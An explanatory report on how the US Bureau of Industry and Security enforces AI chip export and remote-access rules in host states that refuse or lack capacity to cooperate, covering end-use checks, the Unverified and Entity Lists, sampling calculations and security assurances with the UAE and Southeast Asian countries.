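# Enforcing AI compute rules in host states that refuse cooperation

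## Compute rules, host states and the forms refusal takes

Compute rules are government rules about who may hold, rent or use the specialized chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the most developed set, mostly as export controls. Many of the chips are in data centers in other countries, where BIS officers have no police powers. They can ask the local government to let them in, open company records or punish an offender, but the government can refuse.

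The home state is the state that makes the rule and has jurisdiction over the chip's designer or exporter, in most cases the United States. The host state is the state where the chips are located.

### Chips, data centers and rented computing

Under these rules, an AI chip is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centers. Such chips differ from gaming GPUs in their massive parallel processing, high memory bandwidth and special features for AI work, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by the Washington think tank CSIS. A data center is a building that houses servers full of these chips, with the power, cooling and cabling to run thousands of them as one machine. A cloud provider runs data centers and rents out their capacity. The largest providers, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers.

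Renting makes enforcement much harder than it is for machine tools, for example, because the customer sends programs and data over a network and gets results back, and no hardware changes hands. The law firm WilmerHale calls this arrangement "remote access" in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A chip in Singapore, to use an example from CSIS, might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and an inspector can infer almost nothing about which from the chip's location.

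US rules measure computing power in total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

TPP of one H100 ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The calculations from here on use a hypothetical data center in a host state that does not cooperate. It has 10,000 H100-class chips in 1,250 servers, at the typical eight chips per server, for a total of about 158 million TPP.

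### What the rules forbid

Some restrictions depend on the destination country. Before November 2026, exporters needed a license to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, in which a chip, or access to it, reaches a place or user the rules do not allow. Companies with an American headquarters or parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a license, subject to reporting.

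Other restrictions depend on who the customer is. An exporter needs a license to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo (BIS's "Country Group D:5", which includes China), wherever the company itself is located. This requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

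The newest restriction, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns use and has been in force since November 19, 2026. A supplier needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies from the restricted countries. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems such as those run by online shops and social media companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million TPP in total across a single data center or linked ones. TechCrunch put that at about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which is consistent with the H100's 15,800 TPP (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760).

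The restriction also covers chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data center operator that later starts renting capacity above the threshold to restricted customers must itself get a license. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

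In the example cluster, the operator could break the rule by renting out fewer than 8 percent of its chips, and an inspector who walked the aisles would still find all 10,000 in place.

Lawful exports can raise the same difficulty. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. One condition is that the Chinese recipient screen its customers to prevent unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. BIS would need China's permission to check this screening on site.

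### Why American rules follow the chip

Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States, but TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a finished chip can go from there to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States. BIS still claims authority over that chip in two ways.

The Export Administration Regulations continue to apply to an item after its first export. They cover any later reexport (from one foreign country to another) and any "in-country transfer" (a change of user or use within one foreign country). Morrison Foerster point out that the November 2026 control applies to whoever holds the chips, even a holder who had no part in the original sale. The chips also remain controlled when they are built into a foreign-made server, because BIS allows no exception here for products with only a small share of American content.

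The foreign direct product rule brings in goods made outside the United States. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contains several versions, and the one for advanced computing works as follows:

1. The item must be of a listed kind, such as an advanced AI chip or a computer that contains one.
2. It must be the direct product of listed US technology or software. Alternatively, it must come from a plant where the plant itself, or a "major component" of it, is the direct product of such technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, testing equipment included.
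3. It must be going to a destination that the rule covers.

An item that passes all three tests is "subject to" US export rules, but whether a shipment needs a license depends on the destination, user and use.

The plant test gives the rule most of its reach. A plant meets the test if it has one essential machine derived from American technology, and hardly any advanced chip plant does without such machines. BIS has even applied this reasoning to Chinese designs. In May 2025 guidance, summarized in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the agency warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" US export rules.

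The destination test used to cover only certain groups of countries, plus companies from restricted countries wherever they were. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 made it worldwide. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but kept the test's worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster considers a major development.

BIS can also target named foreign parties through its Entity List. Nobody may supply controlled US items to a listed party without a license. For some listed parties, BIS adds a footnote that triggers a wider foreign direct product rule. That rule covers goods far less advanced than AI chips whenever the listed party is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user.

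Whether American statute supports all of this is debatable. BIS used to advise that a company that only provides computing capacity ships nothing to its customer and so falls outside the export rules. WilmerHale reads the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that advice, and notes that BIS had lobbied for a new statute, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it lacked the power. A foreign operator contesting an order can therefore draw arguments from American law as well as its own country's law.

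### Making a rule and enforcing it

International law treats the power to make rules about conduct abroad differently from the power to enforce them there. The classic authority is the Permanent Court of International Justice's judgment in *The Case of the SS “Lotus”* (1927). After a French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas and put in at Constantinople, Turkey arrested and tried the French officer of the watch. France objected, but the court ruled for Turkey.

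The court reasoned that, unless some rule permits it, a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state". It added that this does not in itself prevent a state from applying its law, on its own territory, to things that happened elsewhere. Lawyers call the first power jurisdiction to enforce and the second jurisdiction to prescribe.

The permissive half was controversial from the day of the judgment. It rests on the idea that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit, and Judge Loder rejected that idea in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*. So a host state has a respectable argument that the United States should not regulate the host's data centers at all. The prohibition on acting in another state's territory is much safer to rely on.

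In the case of the example cluster, the United States can declare the operator's conduct unlawful. It can also fine the operator's American subsidiary, freeze its American bank accounts or arrest a director who lands in New York, much as Turkey waited for the ship to come into port. It cannot send officers to seize the servers. Chips that a manufacturer can switch off remotely are hard to classify under this distinction, because the act takes place in the home state but the machines stop in the host state. The *Lotus* passage does not settle which location counts.

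### The four steps of enforcement

Enforcement consists of four steps, and a mechanism that works well for one may do nothing for the next.

Detecting means learning that something has gone wrong, such as 800 of the cluster's chips being used by a customer who should not have them. Attributing means connecting the problem to a particular operator and customer, with evidence good enough to act on. Front companies are meant to prevent this, and Huawei allegedly used them to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS. Ordering means issuing a binding instruction, for instance to cut the customer off or apply for a license. Compelling means bringing about the required result, or penalizing defiance, when the operator ignores the order.

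The table matches the main mechanisms to these steps. Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity or the state of its software. Location verification establishes roughly where a chip is. An operating license is a permission that expires, and a chip without a valid one slows down or stops. A security assurance is a host government's promise to protect imported chips from diversion and misuse.

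| Mechanism | Detect | Attribute | Order | Compel | Where the host comes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site end-use check | Yes | Yes | No | No | Must admit the officers |
| Security assurance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Does the work itself |
| Duties on chip suppliers and cloud operators | In part | Yes | Yes | Only firms with something to lose in the home state | Can forbid disclosure |
| Attestation and location verification | Yes, for the chip | Not the customer | No | No | Can cut the network link |
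| Operating license | No | No | No | Yes, on chips built for it | Can try to defeat it by tampering |
| Intelligence gathering | Yes | Often | No | No | No consent needed |
| Entity List and trade measures | No | No | Yes | Indirectly, through future supply | No consent needed |

Only the security assurance covers all four steps, because the host government carries them out. A home state without that help has to combine several mechanisms, and few of them cover the last step. The Entity List and trade measures mostly affect what the operator can buy next. Among the mechanisms in the table that need no consent, only the operating license can stop chips the operator already has.

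Research on verification between states supports a similar conclusion about the early steps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, describes six ways to check what large clusters are doing: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The paper singles out intelligence as the one method a state may be able to use unilaterally, but other states cannot easily verify the findings and nobody knows how well it would work.

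Hardware controls would still need some cooperation from the host state. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed operating licenses partly for cases where a chip's user refuses a legally required check. But CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) also calls for a way to track who owns the chips and, where required, some form of inspection to make sure nobody has tampered with them. Inspectors would need the host to let them into the country.

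### Five kinds of refusal

Host states fail to cooperate in different ways, and each breaks the chain at a different place.

A host may block visits by withholding visas, or by insisting on a government escort and never supplying one. The home state then loses its on-site evidence, though it may still receive intelligence and the chips' own signals. BIS has a sanction for such cases, the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy an end-use check could not confirm.

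A host may instead make it an offense for the operator to hand customer records to a foreign government. The home state may then know that the cluster exists and is busy but have no proof of who is renting it. BIS has responded by putting the burden on the supplier, who is on notice of a prohibited use if a data center will not provide information about its customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this as a presumption of knowledge, while National Law Review reads it more mildly, as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before it ships. On either reading, the rule affects future deliveries, so an operator who already has its 10,000 chips and wants no more can ignore it for some time.

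Enforcement can fail at the last step, when the home state presents its evidence and the host state declines to prosecute. The host may be acting in good faith, because the operator may have broken no local law. Renting computers to a Chinese company is an ordinary business in most of the world, and breaching American export rules is a crime in the host state only if the host's own statutes make it one.

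Enforcement is harder when the host state is the violator, through a state-owned operator or a ministry that uses the cluster. The government under suspicion is then the one that would have to admit inspectors, release records and bring charges. It also has physical custody of the chips and can work on them for as long as it likes, with whatever laboratory equipment it chooses.

Finally, a host may be willing to cooperate but lack the capacity. Its customs service may not be able to tell one server from another, or the government may have no register of data centers. Even basic information can be missing. CSIS names Malaysia among the main diversion hubs, and The Vanguard USA reports that in November 2026 the country's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. A government that is only starting to collect such figures could not have shared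 them earlier, even if it had wanted to.

From Washington, a host state that is unwilling to enforce the rules can look much like one that is unable to, since in both cases letters go unanswered and no cases reach court. Baker and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from nuclear non-proliferation that inspectors may presume a party who will not cooperate has something to hide. That presumption is sensible when a government turns inspectors away, but not when it has only a handful of export-control officers and needs training and equipment more than a penalty. The November 2026 rule includes a warning for "countries that tolerate evasion", with import restrictions and new license requirements among the possible consequences. Because "tolerate" implies a choice, BIS has to find out whether the host could have stopped the evasion before it can apply the warning fairly.

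## On-site end-use checks and the penalty for blocking them

An end-use check is a visit by American officials to a foreign company that wants to buy, or has already bought, goods under US export rules. It takes place only if the company agrees and the host government does not obstruct it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), which deals with China, describes these checks as BIS's primary means of verifying that nobody has diverted an export. Since October 2022, BIS has been able to penalize the company when the host government blocks a check.

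### From the letter to the rating

BIS runs a pre-license check while it is deciding on a license application, to test whether the buyer is real and reliable. After delivery, it can run a post-shipment verification to test whether the buyer still has the goods and uses them as promised. BIS can order a post-shipment verification even for a shipment that needed no license, according to the law firm Diaz Trade Law's summary of the agency's guidance to companies.

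A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers Russia and Belarus, describes how BIS carries out a check. An export compliance specialist at BIS looks through shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for a shipment that seems risky, and submits a proposed check for approval. The specialist then notifies the foreign company, its government or both. In most cases, an export control officer, a BIS official who works from a US embassy or consulate, arranges and conducts the visit. BIS has these officers in seven overseas locations, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*.

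The company first receives a letter naming the transactions in question and requesting an early date for the check. At the visit, the officer wants to meet someone who understands the whole business and someone who knows the particular deal. The company must show invoices, air waybills and customs declarations, and then either the item or evidence of what happened to it. American rules require foreign recipients of controlled goods to hand over such records on request, though a host state can forbid it. The exporter usually does not attend, although a bad result will affect its sales too.

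After the check, the officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the company is complying. "Unfavorable" means the officer saw signs of a breach, such as goods in the hands of the wrong user. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company had vanished, the host government kept the officer out, or the staff could not account for the item.

An unverified rating can put the company on the Unverified List without any finding of wrongdoing. Diaz Trade Law gives the example of a receptionist who fails to pass on the embassy's letter, which can have the same result as a real diversion. Once BIS has listed a company:

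- Exporters can no longer use license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship certain goods without a license, to supply it.
- Before any shipment that needs no license, the exporter must get a signed statement in which the company identifies itself and agrees to future checks.
- The exporter must file an electronic record of the shipment, whatever its value.

BIS may also look harder at license applications that involve the company. These measures burden trade without stopping it outright. A buyer of AI chips in a country where every shipment already needs a license would notice little beyond the tougher review. The signed promise to accept future checks also means little if the company's government blocked the check.

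### China's Ministry of Commerce

In China, the Ministry of Commerce decides whether an on-site check goes ahead, and it also learns of many deals in advance. According to the International Trade Administration, an American exporter applying for a license to ship controlled items worth more than $50,000 must generally have its Chinese customer obtain an "End-User Statement" from the ministry.

The United States and China were arguing about access for end-use checks long before AI chips existed. Under Norman Mineta, who became Commerce Secretary in 2000, the U.S. Department of Commerce said that most of its checks in China had been on high-performance computers and that it was still working with the ministry's predecessor to complete the rest.

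In April 2004, a Chinese vice minister and Kenneth Juster, the US under secretary in charge of BIS, exchanged letters that set out procedures for end-use visits. According to the fact sheet in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004), the understanding also created a way to consult about disputes, and the department expected it to allow more high-technology exports to China. Six months later, Juster told reporters that visits were going ahead on schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions. In his speech, in USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), he said BIS could be more flexible about licenses for countries that gave it access, but not for those that refused.

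The procedures did not guarantee a useful visit. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, said in 2022 that the ministry had routinely "constrained" checks during her time in government and had sometimes allowed only half a day for one. She also doubted that officials could be confident that nobody had doctored the books they saw (Export Compliance Daily, *New UVL Policies Could Lead to More Entity Listings*). She was by then a trade lawyer arguing for a harder line, but an unnamed source gave the South China Morning Post a similar account from the same period. The source said that visits often did not happen or were postponed, and that the stated reason was Covid-19 controls or conflicting schedules.

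If the ministry lets the officer in for only half a day, BIS can treat the visit as inadequate and rate the company unverified, because its test is whether the officer could complete the check satisfactorily. But unlike after a refusal, BIS then has to argue about how long a proper visit takes, and the ministry can point out that it let the officer in.

### Two periods of 60 days

BIS changed the terms on October 7, 2022, the day it announced its first broad controls on advanced chips for China. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) created a new ground for putting a company on the Entity List: a "sustained lack of cooperation" by the host government that prevents a check. On the same day Matthew Axelrod, the BIS official in charge of enforcement, issued a memorandum with deadlines. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*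 describes them as follows:

1. BIS requests a check. If 60 days pass without one, it begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List.
2. If another 60 days pass after that listing, and the host government is the reason the check has not happened, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List.

A company with a clean record can therefore face Entity List proceedings in a little over four months because a ministry did not answer a request for a check. BIS acknowledged this in the rule, which allows for a risk that arises from circumstances outside the company's "own control". The agency argues that it cannot prevent diversion if it cannot carry out checks, and that the danger is the same whether the company or its government blocks them.

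A missed deadline starts a proceeding but does not decide its outcome. Each Entity listing is voted on by a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee needs a majority to add a company and a unanimous vote to remove one. Getting off the Unverified List is much easier, because one senior BIS official can approve it once the company has shown it is legitimate. The company therefore has good reason to complete its visit before the second period runs out.

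Critics can object that this policy punishes companies for something they did not do. The practical argument for it is that BIS has little direct influence over a foreign ministry, but a company with something to lose may be able to lobby its own government. That works only if the company wants American goods and its government cares whether it gets them.

### How China responded

BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List that day and removed nine others whose legitimacy it had confirmed. The additions included Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a state-backed memory chip maker, ShanghaiTech University, and a subsidiary of Naura, China's top maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. For companies already on the list because their government had blocked checks, the second period began at once and ended on December 6, 2022. BIS did not announce which of the 31 it had listed because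 of blocked checks, so Akin Gump could not tell which of them faced the deadline.

Some of the companies moved quickly. The South China Morning Post reported initial talks between US officials and Naura, and its source said the deadlines had made affected companies much more anxious to find a solution. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) reported that by early December Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, saw a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry and credited the October policy. Estevez was assessing his own agency's policy, but post-shipment verifications also jumped, according to the inspector general's figures. US fiscal years begin in October, so fiscal 2023 began a week before the memorandum.

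| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications | Roughly one per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 exports |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 exports |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 exports |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 exports |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 exports |

The number nearly quadrupled in a year. The deadlines probably helped, since companies and officials both described a change within weeks, while China's Covid-19 restrictions were still largely in place. How much they helped is unclear, because China dropped most of those restrictions in December 2022, which removed one of the usual reasons for postponing a visit. The figures also combine the mainland with Hong Kong and include a few verifications that BIS approved but its officers never made.

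YMTC's case is harder to interpret. BIS put the company on the Entity List in December 2022, about when the second period ended, which suggests it was applying the new policy. But American lawmakers had been pressing for that listing for months, as Export Compliance Daily reported, so BIS might well have listed YMTC without any deadline.

The removals of October 2022 are also weaker evidence than they look, because the nine companies were cleared before the deadlines existed. Seven of them had been on the Unverified List only since February of that year, which suggests that a company can be cleared within months if its government cooperates.

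### Where the threat is weaker

Russian companies had less reason to press their government to allow on-site checks. BIS imposed strict controls on Russia and Belarus in February 2022 and, as a matter of policy, denies license applications for the restricted items. A company that can no longer buy the goods lawfully loses little by being added to another list. BIS also had other grounds for acting against such companies. It told auditors that it had added more than 815 parties in Russia, Belarus and elsewhere to the Entity List for aiding the war effort.

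BIS specialists concentrated instead on shipments that might reach Russia through a third country. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, export control officers made 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus, and 94 of them, about one in seven, ended with an unverified rating. The Office of Inspector General then looked at what BIS did about those 94:

- None of the 29 unverified checks in fiscal 2022 led to an Unverified listing. In fiscal 2023, 8 of 65 did.
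- Specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated the parties in 19 further cases. One was a company that had not answered the request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be.
- BIS also failed to put 15 of the parties on its internal watch list, which triggers closer review of license applications. It took up to 706 days to add some of the others.

Fiscal 2022 ended a week before the memorandum, so the zero for that year is not evidence of how the new policy works. The 8 of 65 is better evidence. Akin Gump understood the memorandum to mean that any party that missed the first deadline would go on the list. But BIS's internal guidance leaves the nomination to its staff, and supervisors blamed some omissions on turnover. The auditors did not separate companies whose governments had blocked a visit from companies that had disappeared. Even so, a foreign ministry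 that studied these figures would have reason to doubt that BIS always follows through.

The operator of the example cluster is in a stronger position than Naura but a weaker one than a Russian arms maker. An Entity listing would make replacement parts and newer chips hard to get, which would hurt the operator at once if it planned to expand, but much less if it had a stock of spares.

### Officers, money and paperwork

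BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 54 were pre-license checks and 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. BIS export control officers made about 88 percent of them. In fiscal 2004, Juster reported about 600 visits in close to 100 countries, with five officers in post or about to start.

The total number of checks has roughly tripled in two decades but still averages only 25 per country. In China and Hong Kong, the 174 verifications in fiscal 2024 covered about 0.01 percent of exports. BIS chooses these shipments based on risk, so a large order of AI chips is more likely to be checked than that percentage suggests. But the selection is haphazard. One specialist searched shipments from the previous 12 months while another went back five years, and most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not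 mention the agency's targeting guide.

BIS may get more money for enforcement. Its enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal 2025 for checks, investigations and prosecutions, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) asks Congress for about $239 million for all the agency's defense-related work, roughly double the fiscal 2024 figure, partly to expand enforcement overseas. The annual report describes a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026 but doesn't give a number.

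BIS misses some visits for reasons other than staff shortages and foreign obstruction. The Office of Inspector General reviewed 642 verifications for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024 and found 99 still open in BIS's case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which covered exports worth about $1.75 million. BIS had not closed the other 76 on time, and half of those had been open for more than a year. Managers learned of the problem from the auditors, who blamed poor supervision and a computer system that cannot send reminders. BIS accepted both of the audit's recommendations but disputed the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of it.

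These lapses weaken BIS's position with a host government, because an agency that has lost track of its own requests will have trouble showing that a ministry ignored them for 60 days. Poor records cause a similar problem later. In the Russia audit, 111 of the 157 checks that the inspector general reviewed had no supporting records or evidence in the case system. Specialists produced documents for 79 of them when asked, but for seven they could not find even the officer's trip report.

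A 2025 amendment to the export control statute requires BIS to report to Congress every year on end-use checks, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

### What a visit can establish about 10,000 chips

Suppose the host state relents and gives an officer half a day at the example cluster. Four hours for 1,250 servers is less than 12 seconds each, so a full count is out of the question. A random sample works much better. The officer takes the exporter's list of serial numbers, picks some at random and asks to see those servers. If the operator has sold 100 of the 1,250, or 8 percent, the chance of picking at least one missing server in a sample of 36 is:

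1 − (1 − 0.08)³⁶ ≈ 0.95

At two minutes per server, this takes 72 minutes. If only eight servers are missing, the officer has to check about 390 for the same 95 percent chance, which takes 13 hours at the same pace.

The calculation assumes that the exporter kept a complete list, that the officer chooses which servers to see and that the serial numbers are genuine. The sample is unreliable if an escort leads the officer to a particular row of machines, or if an operator moves labels between servers and the officer cannot open them to check the chips inside.

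On-site visits work best against front companies. A company that claims to run a data center needs a building with enough power and cooling, and an officer can quickly see whether it has one. Large diversion schemes can depend on front companies. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers to China through "cut-out companies in Southeast Asia", according to BIS's annual report. If BIS had picked that shipment for a check and the host state had let the officer in, a visit to the front company after the servers had left should have led to an unfavorable or unverified rating.

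With a real data center, the main difficulty is timing, because a successful check shows only that the chips were there on the day of the visit. The operator knows the date in advance and may have had weeks to prepare. For the inspection, it can borrow back servers it has lent out, or it can wait until the officer leaves and ship the machines the following week.

An on-site check shows even less about who is using the servers. BIS's usual documents suit a sale of goods. A waybill and a customs declaration can show that a server arrived, but not who rents it over a network. To identify the customer, the officer would need contracts, payment records and usage logs. The operator keeps all of these and could withhold or alter them, and the customer named in a genuine contract could be a front. A restricted customer could also start renting the day after the visit.

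Frequent, unannounced visits would make such tricks riskier, but BIS is far from able to make them. If the cluster's servers had arrived in China in 50 shipments, and BIS had checked shipments at random at its fiscal 2024 rate, the chance of at least one verification would have been about 1 in 200. BIS's focus on risky goods should raise those odds considerably. But an operator that had passed one check could expect a long wait before the next, and the host government would again have to agree to it.

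## Security assurances between governments

A host government that wants American AI chips can offer a security assurance. The government agrees to do much of the checking itself, and in return the United States lets buyers in the country have the chips. If local law allows it, the host's police and regulators can enter a data center on any day of the year and demand its customer contracts, powers that an American officer on a half-day visit lacks.

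### What each side gives

A full assurance contains four promises:

- **Physical security.** The host makes sure that operators guard the servers and that no server leaves the site without permission.
- **Customer screening.** Operators find out who owns and controls their customers, and turn away restricted ones.
- **Reporting.** The host or its operators tell the home state which chips have arrived, where they are and who uses them.
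- **Access for auditors.** The host admits American officials or independent auditors, who test whether the reports are true.

Without audits, BIS has to take the host's word for the rest.

In return for these promises, the home state can approve license applications more readily or let named recipients buy chips without a license. License-free access is worth more to the host because deliveries do not have to wait for a decision in Washington, but BIS can then no longer examine each shipment in advance.

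A promise between governments does not by itself bind the company that runs the servers. If the host has no law requiring data centers to identify their customers, its government may be unable to collect the information it has promised to share. Such a law would also let the host prosecute an operator that would otherwise have broken only American rules.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have turned this exchange into a general system. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as offering large clusters of chips to "entities and destinations willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". It combined assurances from host governments with a data-center authorization that let approved operators receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. BIS never enforced the rule, so it provides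 no evidence on whether governments would have kept their promises. The formal rescission in November 2026 abolished the data-center authorization, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS's older, more general program for approved foreign buyers survives, according to National Law Review.

### The United Arab Emirates

BIS extended some of its chip controls to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and several other countries in October 2023. It had seen Chinese entities using third countries to get restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

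In May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperation in AI and semiconductors. BIS cited the framework in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, and appeared in the Federal Register four days later. The rule removed the UAE from two groups of countries that BIS associates with weapons proliferation. It also put the country in a favored group that includes Japan and South Korea, according to *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026). The July rule gave Saudi Arabia nothing comparable.

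BIS exempts AI chip shipments to the country from the license requirement only if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list.

| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for AI chips? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense | No | None specific to agencies |
| State-owned corporations, and contractors or grantees of agencies | Yes | The agencies' approval does not cover them |
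| G42 and Core42 | No | Approval ends on April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | None specific to these companies |
| MGX, a company headquartered in the UAE | Yes | BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Other companies | Yes | May apply to join the approved list |

G42 is an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi, and Core42 is its subsidiary for data centers and cloud services. Their approval lapses after 270 days unless BIS announces otherwise. To stay on the list, they must either become "U.S. companies", a term the rule does not define, or apply again.

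The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on an application, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The decision depends partly on the applicant's compliance record. The National Law Review calls the process "undefined", because BIS has given no guidance on what this kind of application must contain.

At first, the license-free route for the most powerful chips rested on a statement in the July rule's preamble that BIS would not enforce the license requirement against approved recipients. Mondaq noted that the rule amended the requirement itself only for a less powerful category of chips. Holland & Knight describes the November rule as containing both a license requirement for the UAE and an exception for transactions that involve only approved entities.

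The July rule is much more specific about what the United States gives than about what the UAE promises. It cites the UAE's "commitment to implementing effective export controls to protect sensitive technology" and the presence of a BIS export control officer in the country. It contains no standard for guarding a data center, no schedule of reports from the Emirati government, no right of entry for auditors, and none of the terms of the May 2025 framework. A reader of the rule alone could not tell what would breach the assurance.

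Even the location of the chips is too vague for an officer planning an end-use check. BIS left the addresses of G42 and Core42 blank, and a note lets approved companies receive goods at any of their addresses in the UAE. The note refers to a license exception that neither company is eligible for, so it is unclear how the note applies to their chips.

Approved recipients still have to obey BIS's separate restrictions on particular uses and users. These now include the November control on remote access, so G42 would need a license before renting a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company.

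### Five countries under review

BIS assesses the host government's conduct each time a company applies for a license in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to National Law Review, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. A company in Kuala Lumpur with a clean record could therefore lose a license because of its government's behavior, much as a Chinese company can be put on the Unverified List because a ministry blocked a visit. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

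Applications for the UAE get a presumption of approval under the same rule, while those for Singapore are reviewed case by case. Cooperation alone does not easily explain the difference, since Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, praised Singapore's record of working with American export officials in a briefing reported in The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. Trade routes probably matter more. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, said in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies over the past two years had gone through Southeast Asia.

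For American-owned operators, BIS requires monthly reports from exporters instead of a license. Each report must list the parties and their ultimate parents, any other end users, the destination, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date. This gives BIS a record of deliveries without the host state's help. But the reports cover only the sale, so BIS will not learn from them about a customer who starts renting the chips a month later.

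Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said his government can facilitate American checks on companies in the country. The two governments also agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, suggests that such arrangements also need to cover what Washington tells the host government. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed illegally diverted billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. The company says its business is lawful. Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, but its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the government learned only around June that the US Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to conduct post-shipment verifications at Megaspeed.

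According to Teo in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, Singapore then asked for help checking Megaspeed's declarations about the movement of its servers. She said that Singapore received very little help from Supermicro, the American manufacturer, and that it had told US officials so. She declined to speculate about why, and said that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information. Even so, a host cannot trace missing servers without the seller's records, which may be in the home state.

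In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit under its own law to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. People moving items not yet on its list of strategic goods had to give 30 days' notice, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025). The permit helps against smuggling, but it gives the government no information about who rents chips that stay in Malaysia.

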